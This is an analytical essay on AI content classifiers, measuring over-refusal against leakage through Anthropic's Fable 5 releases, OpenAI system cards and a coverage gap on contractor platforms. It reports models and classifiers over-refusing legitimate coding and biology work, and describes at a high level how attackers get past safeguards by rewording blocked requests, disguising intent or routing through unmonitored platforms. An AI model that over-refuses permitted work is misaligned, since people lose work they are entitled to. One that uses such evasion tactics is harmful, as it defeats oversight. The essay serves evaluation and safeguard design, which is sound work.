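Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was angry that he could lose access without being told. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everybody else, and so increase its own power without slowing the field. Notifying users would address Lambert's objection but not Howard's, because Howard disagreed with Anthropic about which requests the classifier should target. A better classifier could not settle that disagreement.

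The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as a result. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company's explanation that it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly. Visible ones are easier to bypass, so the classifier has to flag more.

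An attacker who can see each block can keep rewording the request until one version gets through. To keep the same recall, the developer then has to block more harmless requests, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

Anthropic was probably still right to make the change. A researcher who sees a notice can use another tool, while one who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it for weeks. Over-refusals would increase, but each would do less harm. Users also can't report an error they don't know about, so the only evidence that the hidden version made few false positives would have been Anthropic's own count. To show how much the change increased over-refusals, the company would have to publish the share of harmless machine-learning requests that each version flagged.

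### The Amazon report and the export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's hacking safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

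The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. According to CyberScoop, the controls were lifted after an agreement with the Commerce Department that included new safeguards. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic maintained that the researchers had only entered the safety margin and obtained routine defensive work. If so, the margin worked as intended, because they crossed the boundary without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that interpretation, but it also reported that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

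The episode points to a drawback of a wide margin. The more harmless content a developer blocks, the more ways there are to "break" the safeguards without reaching anything harmful. Outsiders who hear of a successful bypass may not ask whether it reached harmful content or only harmless content that was also blocked.

Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier targets the reported prompt and leaves the model's abilities unchanged, so the 99% figure is little evidence of how well it blocks other ways of asking.

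Whether this was an improvement depends on how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocked. Suppose the d′ = 3 detector blocks 1% of harmless requests and 75% of target requests, and a fifth of the target requests it misses use one particular technique. A new classifier that stopped nearly all of that fifth would raise recall to about 80%. Lowering the old threshold would achieve the same recall while blocking about 1.5% of harmless requests. The new classifier is better than lowering the threshold only if it adds less than about half a percentage point to the false positive rate. Anthropic didn't say how much its own classifier added.

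A little outside evidence suggests that the effect was noticeable. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on the Apex Sway coding benchmark after the relaunch than in June. The score dropped most on observability tasks, in which a programmer uses logs and other records to work out what running software is doing. One benchmark is weak evidence, and the score may have changed for other reasons, but Anthropic had warned that harmless work of this sort could be affected.

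Anthropic had a strong reason to accept more false positives. A bypass that it considered minor had taken its best public model offline for 19 days, so another bypass could be extremely expensive for the company even if it harmed nobody. Programmers bore much of the burden of the stricter filter. A cost ratio based on Anthropic's own losses would have been higher here than one based on harm to the public.

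### The biology update in August

Anthropic changed the biology block on 7 August. It rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

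It expected a much smaller drop in total fallbacks on some products than on others. We can use the difference to estimate how many fallbacks biology had caused on each. If biology caused a share s of all fallbacks, the update removed 85% of those, and the rest stayed the same, then:

fall in total fallbacks = 0.85 × s

For Claude.ai, the consumer app, total fallbacks were expected to fall by 67%, so s is 0.67/0.85, or about 79%. The table gives the same calculation for Cowork (an agent for office work), Claude Code (the coding tool) and the platform developers use to build their own products. The last column is the share of the remaining fallbacks that biology would cause.

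| Product | Expected fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before | Biology's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% | 1% |

The 85% drop in biology fallbacks may not hold equally on every product. But biology fallbacks can't fall by more than 100%, so biology must have caused at least 67% of the fallbacks on Claude.ai, where people ask about symptoms and lab results. On Claude Code, about four fifths of the fallbacks came from other safeguards, so the August update hardly helped programmers.

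Professional biologists gained little, because Anthropic still sent dual-use work such as virology to a weaker model. By then, however, the weaker model was Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, an improvement that a count of fallbacks doesn't show. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 answers biology questions without any fallback of its own because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

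Anthropic made two different claims about the update, that the boundary had moved and that the classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. Suppose the launch version blocked 95% of harmless biology questions and the update cut that by 85%, to about 14%. A detector with a d′ of 2 could reach that rate by raising its threshold, but its recall would drop from nearly 100% to 82%. For 99% recall at that same rate, the new classifier would need a d′ of 3.4.

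The classifier probably improved somewhat, since Anthropic had retrained it on much more detailed rules about what to allow. The company also checked that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 99% or 85% of the time, and because Anthropic fears a catastrophe in this subject, that difference matters more than the 85% fall in fallbacks. Comparing the old and new versions' recall on the same set of disguised biology requests would show whether the update made the classifier miss more of them.

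### Fable 5.1 and security work

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it moved the boundary for hacking. The new model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but still not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form that companies usually distribute. Defenders tend to have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't, so the form of the program is some evidence of whether the user is a defender or an attacker. But attackers can read open-source code too, and Anthropic accepts that some people examine binaries for innocent reasons.

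Press reports used different measures of the effect. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, while ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported a 60% reduction in false positives. These measures differ because an intervention can be a correct block. Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. That figure probably refers to the August improvement, since Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 had the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

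Part of the 60% drop in interventions came from the new permission to scan source code, so the drop alone doesn't show how much the classifier improved. Suppose Fable 5 intervened 100 times and Fable 5.1 would intervene 40 times on the same work. If 60 of the original interventions were for source-code scans, the policy change explains the whole drop and the classifier may be no better than before. If 30 were, interventions on everything else fell from 70 to 40, or by 43%. A breakdown by type of request would show which case is closer to what happened.

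The system card has better evidence that the curve rose. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as those spent patching known flaws or responding to attacks. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5. Anthropic had already classed such work as harmless in July, so the permission to scan source code doesn't explain the drop. Fable 5.1 also held up about as well as Fable 5 against Anthropic's automated attacker. A better detector would produce this combination of fewer false positives and similar leakage.

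Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, whose safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Anthropic attributed this to the model's greater hacking ability. In one of its tests, Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version, built a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. A leak from the stronger model would probably do more harm, so under the cost-ratio rule its classifier should have a lower threshold, even if it is as good as the one for Opus 5.

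The published results for both versions of the model also gave a rough measure of how much the safeguards hindered harmless users. TechSpot reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The difference equals about one in twelve of the tasks Mythos 5.1 can do. This gap probably understates how often the safeguards interfered, because the fallback model would have completed some of the blocked tasks.

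Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### Fable 5.2 in November

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early tests, it blocked 55% fewer requests than the previous model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*), and Anthropic considers its safeguards equally strong. This figure can't be meaningfully multiplied with September's 60% reduction to estimate how many of the original blocks remain, because the September figure was for interventions per session among some users, and the November one is for requests in a test.

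Most of Anthropic's products still send flagged requests to the same two Opus models as in September, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. This gap is much smaller than the one on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September, but the tests are different, so it doesn't show that the safeguards have become less of a burden. Professionals whose work the safeguards still block can apply for Mythos through verification programmes for security and life sciences. Anthropic had recently expanded these programmes, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

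If Fable 5.2 blocks 55% fewer harmless requests with no more leakage, its detector must be better, though the improvement needn't be large. Suppose a detector blocks 1% of harmless requests and 75% of target requests. Blocking only 0.45% of harmless requests while still blocking 75% of target requests would require raising d′ from 3 to about 3.3. If the developer only raised the threshold, the detector would block 65% of target requests. Detecting that drop reliably would require sending both versions a few hundred target requests that are hard enough for some to get through.

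## What do AI companies publish, and what can be worked out from it?

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. The cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 report both over-refusal and leakage, but rarely for the same system on comparable requests.

| Test | Measure of leakage | Measure of over-refusal | Requests | System tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
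| Anthropic, single requests | Harmful requests that got a harmless response | Harmless requests refused | 16 policy areas, seven languages | Model alone |
| Anthropic, long conversations | Conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout | None | Simulated users | Model alone |
| Anthropic, hacking | Harmful examples flagged | Defensive work blocked | Harmful examples and, separately, real traffic | Model with classifiers |
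| OpenAI, production benchmarks | Responses that OpenAI's policy allows | Helpfulness on legitimate requests | Difficult cases based on real use | Model alone |
| OpenAI, fixed jailbreaks | Attacks refused | None | Prompts written by attacker models | Model alone |
| OpenAI, repeated jailbreaks | Resistance to every one of n attempts | None | Attackers that adapt | Model alone |

The Anthropic rows are for Fable 5.1 and the OpenAI rows are for GPT-6 Astra. "Model alone" means the model without the classifiers used with it in the product.

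OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that OpenAI deliberately built its production benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. The error rates are therefore much higher than in ordinary traffic. The fixed jailbreak tests make earlier GPT models look worse than they would on a neutral set, because attacker models wrote the prompts to get past those models. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for these tests. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helps show whether Astra can resist more than the attacks it was trained on.

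OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If the two models refused the same share of harmless requests, the difference would be a gain in d′ of about 1.1. More useful evidence comes from a chart on which Astra did better than its predecessors both at handling harmful requests safely and at helping with legitimate ones. Moving a threshold can't improve both, so the chart suggests that Astra has a better detector, at least for those requests.

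No single pair of rates could describe Astra, though, because its operating point differs between groups of users. OpenAI trained it to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, and to apply stricter rules to users under 18. OpenAI has also released a newer model, covered in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI both change their tests between cards and rerun older models on the new versions. Comparisons within a card are therefore much more reliable than those between cards, and comparing one company's rates with the other's would be meaningless.

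An outside test can compare companies directly, as RefusalBench did with protein-design prompts. When openly harmful requests were treated as the ones to refuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a d′ of 3.5, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B almost never refused anything. These results cover one subject, and Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. For models with published weights, such as Llama and Kimi, testing the model without filters is most relevant because anyone can run it that way.

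### Working through Anthropic's tables

Anthropic tested each model on harmful and harmless single requests in two configurations: through the API with no system prompt, and with the system prompt from Claude.ai. If we treat a harmless response to a harmful request as a block, each pair of rates gives a rough d′. For Opus 5 without the prompt:

d′ = z(96.34%) − z(0.09%) = 1.79 − (−3.12) = 4.9

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no prompt | Harmless refused, no prompt | d′, no prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai | Harmless refused, Claude.ai | d′, Claude.ai |
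|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | undefined | 99.53% | 0.34% | 5.3 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 4.9 | 98.54% | 0.47% | 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 4.4 | 99.20% | 1.54% | 4.6 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 5.6 | 99.54% | 0.59% | 5.1 |

With the Claude.ai prompt, every model handled more harmful requests safely but also refused more harmless ones. d′ barely changed for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The size of the drop for Fable 5 is uncertain because it depends on an over-refusal rate of 0.01%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. If the true rate was 0.02%, d′ fell by only about 0.3. The prompt therefore seems mostly to have moved the threshold, which for Opus 5 fell from an implied 3.1 standard deviations above the average harmless request to 2.6.

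We can also work out roughly how many over-refusals the prompt causes for each leak it prevents. Suppose a model receives a million requests on sensitive subjects, 100 of them harmful. At the rates in the table, adding the prompt to Fable 5.1 would prevent about five leaks and cause about 3,400 more over-refusals, or about 700 per leak prevented. On Sonnet 5, it would cause about 3,800 per leak prevented. Someone who thought a leak was as bad as 1,000 over-refusals would want the prompt on Fable 5.1 but not on Sonnet 5.

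Fable 5.1's d′ without the prompt is undefined because the model refused nothing harmless. Anthropic's tables don't give the number of prompts, but their margins of error allow a guess. If a rate p comes from n independent responses and has a standard error s, then:

n = p(1 − p)/s²

Fable 5.1's score of 94.67% has a margin of 0.73 percentage points. That implies about 950 responses if the margin is one standard error, or about 3,600 if it is a 95% interval. Opus 5's margin is only 0.16 points, and the same calculation gives about 14,000 or 53,000 responses. Anthropic may have graded far fewer responses from Fable 5.1 than from Opus 5, or it may have calculated the margin differently.

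If the harmless test was equally small, Fable 5.1 could have refused nothing in it and still have a true over-refusal rate of up to 0.3%, or 0.08% with the larger estimate of the test's size. Its d′ would then be at least 4.3, or 4.8 with the larger estimate. So it could easily be no better than Opus 5 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, even though it refused none of the harmless ones in the test.

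### Why these are not true operating points

The biggest problem with this calculation is that a harmless response isn't necessarily a refusal. A model that answered every question with vague generalities would give a harmless response to 100% of harmful requests and refuse 0% of harmless ones. Its d′ would be infinite, even though it couldn't distinguish the two kinds of request and its answers would be useless. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to grade how helpful the answers to harmless requests were, as OpenAI tries to do in its chart.

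Scores on harmful requests also depend on how the responses are graded. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs, where Anthropic's conservative grading often counted harm-reduction advice as a failure. The lower score may therefore reflect a disagreement about harm reduction as much as a failure to recognise harmful requests.

Anthropic describes the single requests as clearly harmful or clearly benign. A d′ of about 5 is good on clear cases, but it would be lower for telling a disguised attacker from a vaccine researcher. The overall rates are averages over 16 policy areas, so the result in one area could be much worse.

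Longer conversations are harder for the model, but Anthropic measures only leakage in them, not over-refusal. It reports how often the model behaves appropriately when a simulated user tries to steer it towards harm. It has no matching test of harmless users whose long conversations touch on a sensitive subject, so a model that refused everyone after the fifth message would score well.

Anthropic has published the size of one such test, for which it wrote 16 scenarios about influence operations, such as profiling dissidents, and generated ten conversations from each. If all 160 conversations were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.9%. If the ten conversations in each scenario always had the same outcome, that bound would be 17%. The real bound is somewhere in between, so an error bar that treated all 160 conversations as independent would be too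 narrow.

Companies report some results only in words, but these can still be informative. On hacking tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic found the opposite pattern in Opus 5.5, released in late September. When tested without the production safeguards, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious requests least often. We would expect both patterns from a change in strictness, but without the rates we can't tell whether either model also became better or worse at telling malicious requests from benign ones.

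### The model and the product

Anthropic ran the tests in its two tables without its classifiers, so the 0.34% refusal rate it reports for Fable 5.1 on harmless Claude.ai requests may understate how often the product blocks such requests. If the model refuses 0.34% of harmless security questions and the classifiers independently block, say, 5%, users experience an over-refusal rate of 5.3%, almost all of it from the classifiers.

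The classifiers' effect is clearest in hacking. They fired so consistently across Anthropic's tests of hacking ability that the company treats Fable 5.1 as equivalent to Opus 4.8 on those tasks and gives scores only for Mythos 5.1. This is good evidence that the public version adds little for an attacker who asks openly. It also means that a defender whose work resembles the tests gets Opus 4.8, even if the newer model could have helped more.

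Benchmark tables need the same care. On its page for Fable 5.2, Anthropic generally gives scores with the safeguards on, but the hacking and protein-design scores in the Fable 5.2 column come from Mythos 5.2. The labels are clear enough, but a security team that chose Fable because of the 76.3% on a hacking benchmark would be paying for a model it can't fully use without getting into the verification programme.

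Testing only the finished product has the opposite weakness, because one working layer can hide the failure of another. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026), covers several versions of the model tested before its November release, including one with OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off. That version rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening, although earlier models had refused them in the same configuration. Every version with the full production safeguards always refused the task, so testing only the product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

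Suppose the classifiers miss 2% of target requests, and the model refuses 90% of those. The product then leaks on 0.2% of target requests. If the model stops refusing, leakage rises to 2%, but testing the product with 50 target requests would still show no leaks more than a third of the time. Testing the model without the classifiers would reveal the change immediately.

A developer therefore needs both tests, but only the test of the whole product measures the operating point that users and attackers face.

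### Recall from one sample, block rates from another

Anthropic's hacking tests include the classifiers and cover both leakage and over-refusal, but the two rates come from different samples. Anthropic measured recall on harmful examples from the two categories it means to block, prohibited use and high-risk dual use, and Fable 5.1's classifiers caught nearly all of them. It measured over-refusal on defensive sessions that a grader model had picked out of real traffic.

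Putting these two rates into the formula for d′ would probably give too high a value. Suppose a threshold blocks 5% of real defensive sessions. If the harmful examples are blatant and score an average of 4 standard deviations above those sessions, recall is 99% and d′ is 4. Real attackers who disguise their work might average only 2 standard deviations above. The same threshold would then catch 64% of them, and the relevant d′ would be 2.

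A third test comes closer to giving a usable pair of rates. Anthropic had a model grade real traffic in which people were looking for software vulnerabilities. Some requests involved compiled binaries, which Fable 5.1 should block, and others involved source code, which it should allow. Both groups come from the same traffic, so their block rates give a fair operating point for this one activity. Anthropic's chart shows that Fable 5.1 blocks less of the source-code work than Fable 5. Fable 5.1's small advantage over Opus 5 is probably noise.

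Even this test may overstate recall. The traffic came from Anthropic's monitoring probes, and if the probes selected it, any request disguised well enough to evade them would be missing from the sample. Production classifiers that use similar signals would miss the same requests.

### Traffic that the classifier never sees

A classifier can't block a request that doesn't reach it. If coverage is the share of target requests that pass through the classifier, then:

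system recall = coverage × classifier recall

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) revealed a large gap in coverage. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

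A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of what the classifiers would have caught. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that the safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have been hired.

Anthropic later had Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during this period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate safety testing. That is a small number for 133 million exchanges, but it includes only what Sonnet 5 detected. If the model recognised only half of the disguised requests, the true number would be about twice as high.

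The effect on recall depends on what share of target requests went through the contractor platforms, which can't be worked out from the 133 million figure. Suppose the classifiers catch 95% of the target requests that reach them, and the contractor platforms carried 1% of all traffic. If they also carried 1% of target requests, recall for the whole system was 94%. If attackers had discovered the gap and sent 20% of their requests through it, recall was 76%. A test of the classifiers alone would have given 95% in both cases.

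Coverage also affects the false positive rate. The contractors' harmless requests could never be blocked, so including them in an average would make the rate look lower than it was for customers.

### What the law asks for

Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for the two main sets of rules on frontier models, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Companies that sign the European code agree to assess the most serious risks, use safeguards that can withstand attempts to get round them, and report to the EU's AI Office.

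These duties mainly concern leakage, but they don't set a minimum recall or prescribe a standard test. A developer can meet them with a jailbreak contest, a fixed set of prompts or an argument that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Neither set of rules requires a developer to publish its false positive rate, so a company could send every biology question to a weaker model and comply as well as one with an accurate classifier.

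European law is more demanding of online platforms, which must report on the accuracy of their automated moderation under the Digital Services Act. Accuracy is a poor measure when harmful content is rare, as Wei and colleagues showed, but the Act at least treats wrongful removal as something the public should know about.

### The smallest useful report

An outsider could work out an operating point if the developer published how many target requests it sent in testing and how many the system blocked, along with the same two counts for harmless requests on the same subject. Fallbacks should count as blocks. The counts need to come from the whole product at one setting, so the developer would also have to state the model version, the system prompt and the type of user account. An estimate of coverage would connect the test to real traffic.

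Suppose a developer reports that its product blocked 930 of 1,000 disguised target requests and 300 of 20,000 harmless questions from working biologists. Recall is then 93%, the false positive rate is 1.5% and d′ is 3.6. If the classifiers run on 98% of target traffic, system recall is about 91%. Because the developer gave counts and not just percentages, readers can also calculate error bars.

The next version might block only 150 of the same 20,000 harmless questions, and the developer could announce that it had halved its false positives. If the new version still blocks 930 of the target requests, d′ has risen to 3.9 and the detector is better. If it blocks about 888, d′ hasn't changed, and the developer has only raised the threshold.

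The developer would also need to describe how it chose and labelled the requests, and whether attackers could try again after a block. Otherwise it could improve both rates by picking easier requests. Using the same test for several versions helps, as long as the developer doesn't train on it.

Companies have a reasonable objection to publishing all of this, because a table of recall by subject would show attackers where the safeguards are weakest. They could give the detailed results to an outside evaluator and publish only the total. The target prompts can stay private, as RefusalBench's openly harmful prompts already do. The objection is much weaker for false positives, since a count of blocked biologists wouldn't help an attacker much.
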